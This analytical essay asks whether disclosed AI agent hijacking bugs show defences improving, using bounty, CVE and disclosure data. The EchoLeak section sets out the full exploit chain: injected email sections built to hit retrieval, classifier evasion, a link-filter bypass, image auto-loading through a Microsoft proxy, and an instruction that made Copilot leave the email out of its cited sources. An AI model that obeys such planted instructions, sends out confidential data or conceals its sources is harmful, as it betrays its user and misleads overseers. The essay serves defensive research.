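# What publicly disclosed AI agent hijacking bugs show about the progress of defences

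## Agent hijacking and how such bugs become public

AI agent hijacking is an attack in which an outsider gets an AI agent to act for them instead of for its user. An agent is a language model that can use tools to do things like browse the web, send email, edit files or run code. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers (incoming mail, web pages, comments in a code repository), and a stranger who plants an instruction there can sometimes get the agent to carry it out.

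Researchers have reported such bugs in commercial products since 2023. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) listed fourteen cases from April 2023 to February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app, plus three more from the few weeks before the post. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, but researchers kept reporting new ones. Whether that is evidence for or against the defences depends on what a hijack involves and how bugs become public.

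### Instructions and data in one stream

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, describe the working cycle of an agent. It starts with two pieces of trusted text, a system prompt from the developer and a request from the user. The model may look up background documents and reason about what to do before writing a tool call, such as a command to open a web page. Ordinary software executes the call and returns the result, which the model reads before writing the next call. All of this text, trusted or not, accumulates in the context, the text that the model takes as input. Markers show where the user's request ends and a web page begins, but the model processes it all as a single sequence, and text on the page can imitate the request.

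Older software had a similar problem and solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database can never run the text as a command. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, describes a similar flaw in telephone networks, where callers could whistle control signals down the line until a 1980s standard moved those signals to a separate channel.

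In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that language models will get such a cure. A model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text it is given, with no built-in distinction between commands and data. Developers can label outside text as data or train the model to give it less authority. Both measures help, but they add the distinction to a technology that lacks it, and David C sees a good chance that nobody will ever fix the problem properly. OpenAI also said in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025).

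A filter also cannot always recognise an attack by its wording. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." An agent should send the report if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions, but not if the user asked only for a summary.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions directly to the model, for instance by giving a translation service a command instead of text to translate. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read during somebody else's task. David C describes a job applicant who puts invisible text into a CV, telling the recruiter's software to approve it. Jailbreaking is a separate problem in which a user persuades a model to break its own rules. This may embarrass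 the vendor but does not make the model act against the user.

Indirect injection is the main danger for agents, because the attacker needs no account or access. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines agent hijacking as a type of indirect prompt injection. The term is also useful for attacks that exploit a flaw in the software around the model, because in both cases the user's agent ends up acting for someone else.

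### The four links of a hijack

A hijack needs four things in a row, and a defender who removes any one of them stops it.

| Link | In an email assistant | How a defender can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | A message from outside the company | Keep outside mail away from the agent, or screen it for planted instructions |
| A model that complies | The model takes a line in the message for a request | Train the model to disregard instructions in what it reads |
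| Permission or tool | The assistant can open the user's files | Withdraw that access while outside text is in the context |
| Outbound channel or harmful action | The assistant loads a web address with stolen text inside it | Block the request, or ask the user to confirm it |

Willison describes the same chain as a "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, and takes the model's compliance for granted. Outbound channels can be hard to foresee. In one case that Chang and colleagues analyse, an agent copied material from private code repositories into a public one through the ordinary procedure for proposing a code change. In another, the model only printed text, but the Mac's terminal program interpreted some of the characters as a command and sent data out in a network lookup.

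Training makes a model refuse more attacks, but an attacker can rephrase and try again. Participants in the public contest behind NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* hijacked each of 13 leading models at least once. Willison is scornful of filters that vendors advertise as catching 95% of attacks, since 95% is a failing grade in web security. Blocking an action, by contrast, works even after the model has been hijacked, which is why David C recommends putting more weight on safeguards that contain no language model. However, a block covers only the action its designers thought of.

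OpenAI both trains its models to resist attacks and checks what its agents send. According to *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), most attacks OpenAI knows of fail because the trained model refuses. For the rest, Safe Url detects when the agent is about to send a third party information from the conversation, and either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for approval. Web addresses can also leak data, because a site receives the full address of each request. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) therefore says that an agent may load an address automatically only if an independent crawler, with no access to anyone's conversations, has already seen that exact address on the public web. OpenAI argues that a list of trusted sites would not be enough, because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere.

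Most repairs so far have worked by blocking. Willison notes that vendors usually responded to a reported bug by closing the route through which data left. Such a repair can work perfectly and still leave the model as easy to fool as before.

### EchoLeak, from the email to the repair

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, such as Outlook, Word and Teams. When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files and chats and adds whatever looks relevant to the model's context. That context may include emails from outsiders who have no access to Copilot themselves.

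Aim Security co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that the startup's researchers spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot. They reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Ravia (2025) gives the discoverers' own account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. An academic case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), *EchoLeak*, relies heavily on Aim's publication, so it mainly adds structure and dates rather than independent confirmation.

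The attack began with one long email. Retrieval systems like Copilot's tend to pick passages close in meaning to the user's question, so an email about a single subject would seldom come up. Aim split the email into sections, each headed with a routine office topic such as onboarding or leave, and repeated the same instructions under every heading. An employee who asked Copilot about any of those topics could pull a section into the context. The instructions were to find the most sensitive information available and put it in a web address.

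Microsoft had several protections in place. One was a classifier, a program trained to spot injected instructions in incoming text. Aim got past it by addressing the email to its human recipient and never mentioning Copilot or AI. Ravia points out that such a message could easily pass for instructions to an employee, which makes it inherently difficult to detect.

Copilot also deleted external links from its answers, so that users could not send data out by clicking one. The filter caught links written the common way in Markdown, the simple formatting language of Copilot's answers, but missed an alternative notation that puts the address on a separate line. This gave Aim an attack that worked if the user clicked. To remove the need for a click, the researchers had Copilot produce an image instead, because browsers fetch images automatically.

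The Copilot page's content security policy allowed the browser to load images only from listed sites. The attacker's server was not on the list, but various Microsoft services were, so Aim looked for one that would fetch an outside address on request. A SharePoint feature did so if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, and a Teams service did so unconditionally. The browser contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server using an address that contained the secret. OpenAI described the same weakness in trusted-site lists half a year later.

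Copilot normally names the sources behind an answer, and this last safeguard might have alerted the user afterwards. But the email contained an instruction to its "recipient" never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the sources it named.

The third link, the permission, had no effective protection. An outsider's text was in the same context as confidential files, and Copilot's access to those files was not reduced. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation". David C cites a simple rule that would have prevented it: while a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would make Copilot much less useful, because people want an assistant that can read a customer's email and the company's files together.

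Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first "zero-click" flaw in a major AI application. The victim had to be using Copilot but did not have to open the email or follow a link. Willison (2025), writing on the day of publication, called it an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Both descriptions seem fair. Earlier attacks generally needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious document, or could steal only certain kinds of data, while EchoLeak could take anything in Copilot's context.

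Microsoft rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it high, at 7.5. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces both calculations. Microsoft and the database agree that the attack was simple, needed no account and no action by the victim, and exposed confidential data. Their main difference is that Microsoft thought the damage spread beyond the flawed component into other systems, and the database did not.

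The repair took five months, which Gruss told Goldman was "on the (very) high side". Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May, and completed the work on its own servers that month. It told Goldman that the flaw had not affected any customers. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips the overlooked link notation and embedded images from incoming external content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some settings. These changes limit how data can get out and how attacks can get in, but neither makes the model harder to fool.

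### From the finder to the public

A bug report can pass through seven stages, and it can drop out of sight at nearly any of them. Someone discovers the flaw, the vendor's security team judges the report (triage), the vendor may pay the finder, engineers fix the product, the vendor publishes an advisory, the flaw gets a CVE record in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and the finder writes it up.

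At triage, the vendor may decide that the report describes intended behaviour, duplicates an earlier one, or falls outside the rules of its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for valid reports. The public then hears of it only if the finder publishes anyway. Payments often stay private too. Neither Ravia's account nor Microsoft's advisory mentions a payment for EchoLeak.

The fix can also go unannounced. A company that sells installed software has to ship a patch, which outsiders can study. A repair to a cloud service, as Microsoft (2022) explained, reaches every user at once and usually requires nothing of them. For years cloud providers therefore published nothing about such flaws unless customers had to act. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) announced that the company would issue CVE records for critical cloud flaws whether or not customers had to act. That promise does not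 cover flaws rated below critical, so a hijacking bug with a milder rating can still be fixed without an advisory.

EchoLeak met the threshold. Microsoft's notice, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, describes the flaw in one sentence as a command injection that could disclose information. It adds that Microsoft has fully mitigated the problem and that the record exists for transparency. The notice does not mention that the attack came by email or which protections it defeated.

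The CVE record contains little more detail. Microsoft reserved the number on 9 April 2025 and published the record on 11 June, the day Aim publicly disclosed the flaw. Customers never install a numbered version of Copilot, so the version field contains a dash and the record does not show how long the flaw had existed. A single identifier covers the three distinct vulnerabilities Aim counted in its main attack chain and the others it found along the way. The record omits the further problems that Microsoft found in May.

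The write-up is therefore the main public source for how the attack worked, and write-ups depend on somebody wanting to publish. Aim, which develops guardrails against this class of attack, wanted to publish, but waited until Microsoft had finished the repair. It told Goldman it hoped other vendors would "wake up". A vendor's own testers have less reason to go public, and those who find flaws do not always agree with vendors on what to tell customers. In a dispute that predates today's agents, the head of the security company Tenable accused Microsoft of "silently" patching one of two flaws that Tenable had reported in Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft: We Don't Want to Zero-Day Our Customers*.

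### Rarer, harder to find, or moved

The publicly disclosed bugs can be interpreted in three ways. Products may now contain fewer hijacking bugs. The bugs may be about as common as before but take more search effort to find, meaning more time, skill and computing. Or older kinds of product may have become safer while new ones, such as agents that operate a web browser or write software, introduce new flaws.

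If the same effort turns up fewer bugs, they could be rarer or just harder to find. A sharp increase in search effort helps distinguish the two, because it should turn up many more bugs if they are well hidden but not if they are scarce. Bugs may also shift from one place to another, which shows in where they are found but not in a yearly total. EchoLeak alone could support more than one interpretation. Aim's researchers had to get past four protections, so the easy routes into Copilot had presumably closed by early 2025, but this one company got past all four within about three months.

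## What a count of disclosed bugs can and cannot show

The number of hijacking bugs disclosed each year depends on several quantities, only one of which is the number of bugs in the products. A simple model helps separate them.

### A model of the count

Suppose that attackers can reach N products and that each product contains F flaws. Searchers spend E months on each product, and each month of work has a probability h of turning up any particular flaw. Finders or vendors then publish a share q of what turns up. The expected number of disclosures is

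D = N × F × (1 − (1 − h)^E) × q

where 1 − (1 − h)^E is the chance that somebody finds a given flaw at least once in E months. Here are some invented figures for an industry whose products improve over three years.

| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 10 | 20 |
| Flaws in each product | 40 | 20 |
| Chance that a month's work finds a given flaw | 2% | 1% |
| Months of search per product | 5 | 20 |
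| Share of finds published | 50% | 50% |
| Total disclosures | 19 | 36 |
| Disclosures per product | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Disclosures per 100 months of search | 38 | 9 |

By the third year, each product has half as many flaws, and each flaw is half as likely to be found in a month of searching. Disclosures still nearly double, because there are twice as many products and people search each one for four times as long. Disclosures per product fall only slightly, which suggests almost no progress. The improvement is obvious only in the number of disclosures per month of searching, which falls by three quarters.

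Changes in publication habits can affect the total just as much. If finders and vendors published everything in the third year, the count would be 73, even if the products stayed the same. Microsoft changed its own practice in 2024, when it decided to issue CVE records for critical cloud flaws.

The Heartbleed flaw was discovered in 2014 in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the web relies on. According to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020), by the end of 2016 OpenSSL's developers had tripled the number of changes they made each month and had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. The code had also become much less complex. Anyone going by the count alone would have thought that OpenSSL was getting worse. The study concludes that the number of known vulnerabilities is not a useful indicator of security, because a low number may just mean that a project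 makes little effort to find them.

A short search can also find the same number of flaws in two products that contain very different numbers of them. Suppose one product has 10 flaws, each with a 4% chance of being found in a month of work, and another has 40, each with a 1% chance. Five months of work should find about two flaws in either product. Only a much heavier search would show the difference. A hundred months should find nearly all 10 flaws in the first product and about 25 in the second.

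### What each reading predicts

The record of disclosed bugs should look one way if hijacking bugs have become rarer, and another way if they have become harder to find or have moved to new products.

| Evidence | Rarer | Harder to find | Moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per product | Fall, and stay low when people search harder | Fall at constant effort, then recover when people search harder | Fall for older products, high for new ones |
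| Effort or price per bug | Rises | Rises | Rises for older products, low for new ones |
| Steps in a working attack | No clear change, since a surviving flaw can be simple | Increase | Many in older products, few in new ones |
| Repeat findings | Finders keep reporting the same few bugs, and repairs hold | Finders seldom overlap, but variants of repaired bugs keep appearing | Old techniques work again in new products |
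| Mix of surfaces | Roughly stable | Roughly stable | Shifts towards the newest |

Price cannot show whether bugs are scarce or just well hidden, because either makes them more expensive to find. Overlap between independent finders' reports is more useful, since people report the same bugs more often when few remain than when many are hidden. But overlap also grows when more people search or when they use similar tools, so it is good evidence of scarcity only if effort has stayed about the same.

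Attacks take more steps when vendors close the direct routes, as with EchoLeak, where the researchers had to get past four protections. But the number of steps in disclosed attacks also depends heavily on what people choose to write up, and an elaborate attack makes a better article than a simple one.

An industry-wide average makes it easy to miss bugs that have moved from one kind of agent to another. If attacks on email assistants are long and difficult while attacks on browser agents are short and easy, the average could show no change. Different interpretations of the disclosed bugs can also each be right about a different step of the hijack.

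### The same question in ordinary software

Security researchers were arguing about whether bugs run out long before there were agents. Rescorla (2005), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether the work of finding and publishing flaws does any good. Publishing a flaw helps attackers to exploit it on every machine whose owner has not yet installed the repair. On Rescorla's accounting, it is therefore worthwhile only if

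p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

where p is the probability that attackers would have found the flaw themselves, C_private is the damage they would do while only they knew of it, and C_public is the damage after publication. If a program has few flaws, p may be high. If its supply of flaws is practically endless, p is close to zero, and each publication adds harm without making the next flaw any harder to find.

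To test whether the supply of undiscovered flaws was shrinking, Rescorla used ICAT, a public vulnerability database run by NIST, to follow four fixed releases: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. A release that no longer changes should yield fewer new flaws each quarter as people find and repair the old ones. None of the four showed a clear decline. Rescorla then grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for 1999. Even pooling all 1,391 usable flaws, which exaggerates any decline, gave a half-life (the time taken to find half of them) of about two and a half years. The data could not exclude a constant rate of discovery.

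They could not rule out rising effort either, which might have hidden a real decline. Rescorla's only measure of effort was the number of flaws found, which was the quantity under study. Rescorla also suggests that when someone discovers a new class of error, others may quickly find many easy examples and then run out. Reports of a young class of bug, such as prompt injection, could therefore rise and then fall without any improvement in how developers write software.

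Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, thought better dates would help, because ICAT did not reliably record when a flaw had entered the code. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first and keep every change in a public archive. They manually traced 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 to the release in which each first appeared. The oldest release they studied already contained 87 of them.

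Reports of those original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A statistical model of the gaps between reports suggested that people had found about two thirds of all the original flaws by the end of the period. So the supply of undiscovered flaws shrank, but slowly. The median original flaw survived for at least 2.6 years, even though the system's developers were actively looking for such flaws. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added the Firefox browser. Both became more secure with age, although recent developers did not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

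Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they had no measure of the effort spent looking for bugs. Reports would also have fallen if people had lost interest in OpenBSD. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes to the Mozilla project moved in proportion to the number of fixes. A year with few fixes there could mean fewer flaws or fewer people working on them.

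Ozment and Schechter suggest that the cost of finding a flaw may be a better measure than the rate at which flaws are reported. Schechter had earlier argued that in an open market for undiscovered flaws, the price would approximate the labour needed to find one. No such market existed in 2006, and the organisations that bought flaws did not disclose their prices. Bug bounties now provide some prices, though using them as a measure has its own complications.

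They also point out that a count misses any protection that makes a flaw less harmful without removing it. This is a serious limitation for agents, because most fixes for hijacking bugs have worked this way. A vendor that blocks every outbound channel makes its users much safer, even if researchers can keep publishing demonstrations of the model obeying instructions in a stranger's email.

The most convincing decline is in a single class of bug, memory-safety bugs, in Google's phone operating system, Android. These bugs let a program read or write memory it should not touch. The older languages C and C++ allow them, while newer ones such as Rust prevent most of them. Around 2019 the Android team began moving new development to the safer languages and left most of the old code in place. Memory-safety bugs fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025).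 Google (2024) reported that their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over the same years, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) put the share for 2025 below 20%.

This worked without a rewrite of the old code because most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, and the old ones gradually disappear as people find and fix them. Google estimates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Once developers stop adding flaws of a given class, the total for that class drops fairly quickly.

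The share is a better guide than the count, because more searching overall should turn up more bugs of every kind. In 2023 Android had unusually many vulnerability reports, and the number of memory-safety bugs rose slightly while their share continued to fall. The share can still mislead if searchers lose interest in one kind of bug, but Vander Stoep also gives the number of vulnerabilities per line of code. About 5 million lines of Rust in Android had produced one potential memory-safety vulnerability, which Google caught before release. The historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines. One bug is too few to estimate a rate precisely, but even with ten more, Rust's rate would be hundreds of times lower.

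### What agents lack

Rescorla could track a release that no longer changed apart from repairs, so each correct repair left one fewer flaw. Agents change often because vendors replace the model, its instructions and its tools on their own servers, and customers may never see a version number. Reports about a product could therefore drop because the vendor repaired flaws or because it replaced the version people had been testing.

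Only some of the flaws can be traced to when they were introduced. An engineer at Microsoft could presumably work out when Copilot's link filter first missed the notation that EchoLeak used, because the filter is ordinary code. Nobody can trace a model's tendency to follow instructions in an email to a particular line of code. That tendency comes from training and varies with the surrounding wording, and an attack that works on one attempt may fail on the next. It is also unclear what to count as one flaw. EchoLeak has a single CVE identifier, which covers at least three vulnerabilities. Ozment and Schechter used a stated rule to decide when several related reports amounted to one vulnerability.

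Above all, agents lack an equivalent of Rust. Android's developers adopted Rust for new components, which mostly avoided memory-safety bugs as a result. Language models still process commands and data as one sequence, so each new agent built on them starts with the same weakness. Better training and filters may reduce how often that weakness matters, but they resemble the earlier measures against memory-safety bugs, which Google describes as useful, expensive and insufficient.

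### The surge in searching since 2025

AI systems can now find software vulnerabilities without human intervention, and far more people are looking for them. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery. Monthly CVE disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Markovic's account of that research, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The year's total had passed 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026).

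Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed analysis in *SoK*. They examined the 304,028 records published since 2018 in the public CVE list as of 31 October 2026, looking at who issued each record, the type and severity of the flaw, and who was credited with finding it. They counted a flaw as found by AI if the credits named an AI system or its operator, or if an AI lab or vendor included it in a published list of finds. For a smaller set of flaws, they could also work out the age of the faulty code.

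Organisations issued 89,749 records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. Google's January figure is higher, so the two teams evidently counted differently, but both found a steep rise. Records increased in every class of vulnerability and at about two thirds of the largest organisations that issue them.

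In 2025, 268 CVE records credited an AI system with finding the bug, and 2,290 did so between January and October 2026. AI-credited records still made up only 2.4 to 2.8% of all records in each quarter of 2026. Lbath and colleagues treat these figures as a lower bound because most records do not name the tool that found the bug. Markovic adds that CVE records have no standard label for AI discovery and that cloud providers often repair such flaws without requesting a record.

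Wordfence, a security company that pays for reports of flaws in WordPress software, began asking researchers in November 2025 whether they had used AI. The share answering yes rose from 16% to about 66% by the spring of 2026, according to Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research*. Wordfence pays the same either way, so researchers had little reason to lie. But the question covers any use of AI, including minor help, and WordPress software is not typical of the CVE list as a whole. Nobody has measured how much AI contributed to the surge, but its share is probably well above 3%.

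The people searching for bugs have also changed. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 distinct finders credited in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier. People or teams with no earlier credit received 70% of the credits, up from 51% in 2025. That share had previously fallen for several years. According to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026), people reported four times as many vulnerabilities on the code-hosting site GitHub in January to March as in the previous 90 days, and the number of reporters more than doubled.

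Vendors have stepped up their own search for bugs more than outsiders have. Vulnerability records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times in 2026, while those from third parties, such as researchers and bounty programmes, rose 1.6 times. Google itself reported 401 of the 433 vulnerabilities in its Chrome browser in July, according to The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026), so a count of outsiders' discoveries would have missed nearly all of them.

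This is close to the heavy search that the model requires, and the results so far suggest a large pool of undiscovered flaws. Severe bugs that had been in the code for ten years or more turned up 6 to 11 times as often in July to October 2026 as in 2025. New code cannot explain this increase, because these flaws were already there. Some practitioners expect the surge to end once AI systems have searched the existing code, but Lbath and colleagues saw no sign that flaws were running out in the code they could date. Their evidence on age is incomplete. They knew the age of most flaws in the Linux kernel but of only 2 to 3% elsewhere, and most of the increase in old bugs followed the general rise. Still, it would be hard to argue from these figures that the lower counts of earlier years meant that ordinary software had few flaws left.

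More searching also produces more reports that are not confirmed as bugs. Lbath and colleagues cite confirmation rates ranging from about 5% for reports sent to the curl project in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL, another open-source project. Submissions to Wordfence had grown by 453% since October 2025, but that figure does not measure confirmed bugs. Different finders have also started to report the same bugs. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the PHP programming language within six weeks. This is weak evidence that PHP is running out of flaws, because many more people are now searching.

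Attacks did not necessarily increase in step with disclosures either. In July, The Star found no rise in exploited flaws in the US government's catalogue. Google's researchers, using their own data, counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, more than the 127 in all of 2025, but only about one in 431 of the year's disclosures had been exploited. The security firm VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI assistance and could confirm that 14 had been exploited, roughly the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general, The Next Web reported.

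Google counted 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, according to Markovic, with more than 1,500 of them in 2026. That is about four times as many a month as in 2025, a faster rise than for the CVE list as a whole. Half of the 2026 disclosures were in frameworks for building and coordinating agents, such as Flowise and Langflow. Some of the faster growth may reflect more flaws per product, but there are also more such products, and bug hunters may have shifted their attention to them. Many of the flaws are not hijacks. In the software that runs models for other programs, nearly a quarter came from interfaces that anyone could use without logging in, or from servers that attackers could trick into making requests.

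The 2026 surge is also better evidence about some steps of a hijack than about others. AI systems that examine code can find a missing check in a link filter or an unprotected interface, and vendors can repair it. But testers have to attack a model to find out how often it will obey a stranger's email, because this can't be read from the code.

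## Bug bounty totals and prices

HackerOne runs bug bounties for customers including Anthropic, Goldman Sachs and the US Department of Defense. Its annual *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) compares the twelve months to June 2025 with the twelve months before. Valid reports of AI flaws rose 210%, and valid reports of prompt injection rose 540%. Rewards for valid AI reports rose 339%. The number of programmes that had AI in scope or had received a valid AI report rose 270%, to 1,121.

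HackerOne also sells security testing, so it has a commercial reason to pick alarming figures, although the 540% figure may well be correct. HackerOne (2026) put it in the headline of a press release launching a paid service that tests for prompt injection, nearly nine months after the period the figure covers. The original announcement (HackerOne, 2025) gives the percentage without the number of reports used to calculate it.

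That number was probably small. *AI vulnerability reports surge as hackbots reshape cyber risks* (Knowles, 2025) puts the AI rewards at just over $2.1 million, or 2.6% of the $81 million that HackerOne's customers paid in bounties that year. At the platform's average bounty of $1,090, $2.1 million would cover about 1,900 reports, or fewer than two per programme. The year before, AI rewards had been less than half a million dollars.

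### Reports per programme and per researcher

A rise of 210% means 3.1 times as many reports, and a rise of 270% means 3.7 times as many programmes. Dividing one multiple by another gives the change in the average.

| Ratio | Calculation | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI reports per programme | 3.10 ÷ 3.70 | −16% |
| Prompt injection reports per programme | 6.40 ÷ 3.70 | +73% |
| Prompt injection's share of AI reports | 6.40 ÷ 3.10 | +106% |
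| AI reports per AI-focused researcher | 3.10 ÷ 2.11 | +47% |
| Reward per AI report | 4.39 ÷ 3.10 | +42% |

The fall in AI reports per programme is weak evidence that products became safer. Only about 300 programmes qualified in the earlier year, so some 820 of the 1,121 were new, and many of those must have accepted AI reports for only part of the year. If the new programmes joined at an even pace and the older 300 took part throughout both years, reports per programme per year of participation rose by about 32%. HackerOne's definition also distorts the count, because it includes programmes that never listed AI in their scope once somebody sends them a valid AI report.

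Prompt injection reports per programme rose on either way of counting. Products may have become easier to attack, but researchers were also paying more attention to this kind of flaw. In HackerOne's survey, 82% of researchers were developing skills in prompt injection. The category is also wider than hijacking. HackerOne attributes the rise to researchers targeting how models handle user input, which would include commands that researchers type into their own sessions. Nobody outside HackerOne can tell how many of the reports involved text that one person could use to attack another.

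Comparing reports with the number of AI-focused researchers comes closest to adjusting for search effort. The share of surveyed researchers who focused on AI rose from 9% to 19%, a factor of 2.11. If the total number of researchers stayed about the same, the average AI-focused researcher produced 47% more valid AI reports than a year earlier, and about three times as many prompt injection reports. If these flaws had become much rarer or harder to find that year, reports per researcher should have fallen. But the survey counted people, not hours, and the first people to search a newly opened product usually find bugs most easily.

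Bots that hunt for bugs without human help contributed little. Williams writes in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* that they sent HackerOne more than 1,100 reports, nearly half of them valid. But 78% of the valid reports concerned cross-site scripting, an old flaw that lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser, and only about 120 concerned anything else.

### Did growth stop in 2026?

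In the next edition, which covers July 2025 to June 2026, HackerOne (2026) says that valid AI reports grew 222% in two years. If both editions count reports the same way, nearly all of that growth came in the first year, when valid AI reports rose 210%. Growth would then have slowed sharply to about 4% in the second year (3.22 ÷ 3.10 ≈ 1.04), while valid reports of all kinds grew by about 9% to 92,194.

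The editions almost certainly count differently. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said in an interview that the number of programmes with AI assets in scope had doubled in two years (Zorz, 2026, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*). The previous edition reported a 3.7-fold rise in the first year alone, to 1,121. If both figures measured the same quantity, nearly half the programmes would have had to drop AI in the second year, reducing the total to about 600. More likely, the newer figure covers only programmes that formally list AI assets and leaves out those that qualified because they received a report.

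HackerOne may also have changed how it identifies an AI report, in which case the 4% is meaningless. The direction of the trend depends on the edition. Figures in the 2025 edition show a 16% fall in AI reports per programme over one year, while those in the 2026 edition alone show a 61% rise over two years.

The public summary of the 2026 edition gives no figure for prompt injection. It lists two-year growth for system prompt leakage (557%), misinformation (455%) and improper output handling (264%), where software uses a model's output without checking it. If prompt injection reports had stayed at their 2025 level, their two-year growth would have been 540%, the second highest of the four. HackerOne had used the 540% figure to sell a product only months before, so the lack of an update is odd. Injection reports may have fallen, or HackerOne may have categorised them differently.

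There is some evidence that the two editions sorted reports differently. The 2025 edition used categories such as "insecure plugin design" and "overreliance", which come from an older list of ten risks by OWASP, a non-profit organisation that catalogues common software flaws. The categories in the 2026 summary match OWASP's newer list, in which the *LLM Top 10 Pentest Playbook* marks system prompt leakage as new. A report of a chatbot revealing its developer's instructions could therefore count as prompt injection under the old list and as system prompt leakage under the new one. Some of the 557% increase may come from this change in labelling.

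### What vendors will pay for

A bounty's rules determine which discoveries count as valid reports. When Google (2023) first published detailed rules for AI products, it offered rewards for prompt injections that the victim could not see and that changed the victim's account or assets. It also accepted injections into tools whose output was used to make decisions that directly affected a victim. It excluded jailbreaks and other bad output in the researcher's own session, and any problem it already knew about.

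For the next two years these reports belonged to a programme for "abuse risks". Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* describe an ordinary security flaw as a loophole that needs a fix, while an abuse risk often comes with a feature that should stay, so the vendor has to add protection around it. The description of an abuse risk reasonably fits an assistant that reads email from strangers.

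In October 2025 Google launched a separate bug bounty programme for AI. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues were out of scope. Yet two of Google's examples of qualifying bugs, reported in OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, are prompt injections. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other summarises a person's email and sends the summary to the attacker. The two accounts are consistent if Google pays only for what an injection does to a victim, not for showing that an injection works on the model.

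Google pays its largest base reward, $20,000, for reports of bugs that let an attacker change a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as Search or the Gemini app. Reporting the same kind of bug in a standard product, such as the coding agent Jules, earns up to $15,000. Reporting a bug that lets an attacker steal sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either tier. Bonuses can raise the maximum to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

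OpenAI made a similar distinction in March 2026 with a bounty for abuse and safety risks. According to SecurityWeek, the programme covers design or implementation issues that lead to material harm. Anthropic has run time-limited bounties on new models, which would produce bursts of reports however secure the models were. No payment for EchoLeak is public, so nobody can compare even that well-documented hijack with Google's price list.

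Scope rules alone can produce a trend. For example, researchers might find 100 working injections in a product every year, of which 50 only make the assistant tell its user something false, 30 leak data, and 20 change the user's account.

| Rule | Valid reports a year |
|---|---|
| Pay for any injection | 100 |
| Pay only for changes to an account | 20 |
| Pay for changes to an account and for leaks | 50 |

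Although the product is equally easy to attack under all three rules, a vendor will receive 150% more valid reports after moving from the second rule to the third, and half as many after moving from the first to the third.

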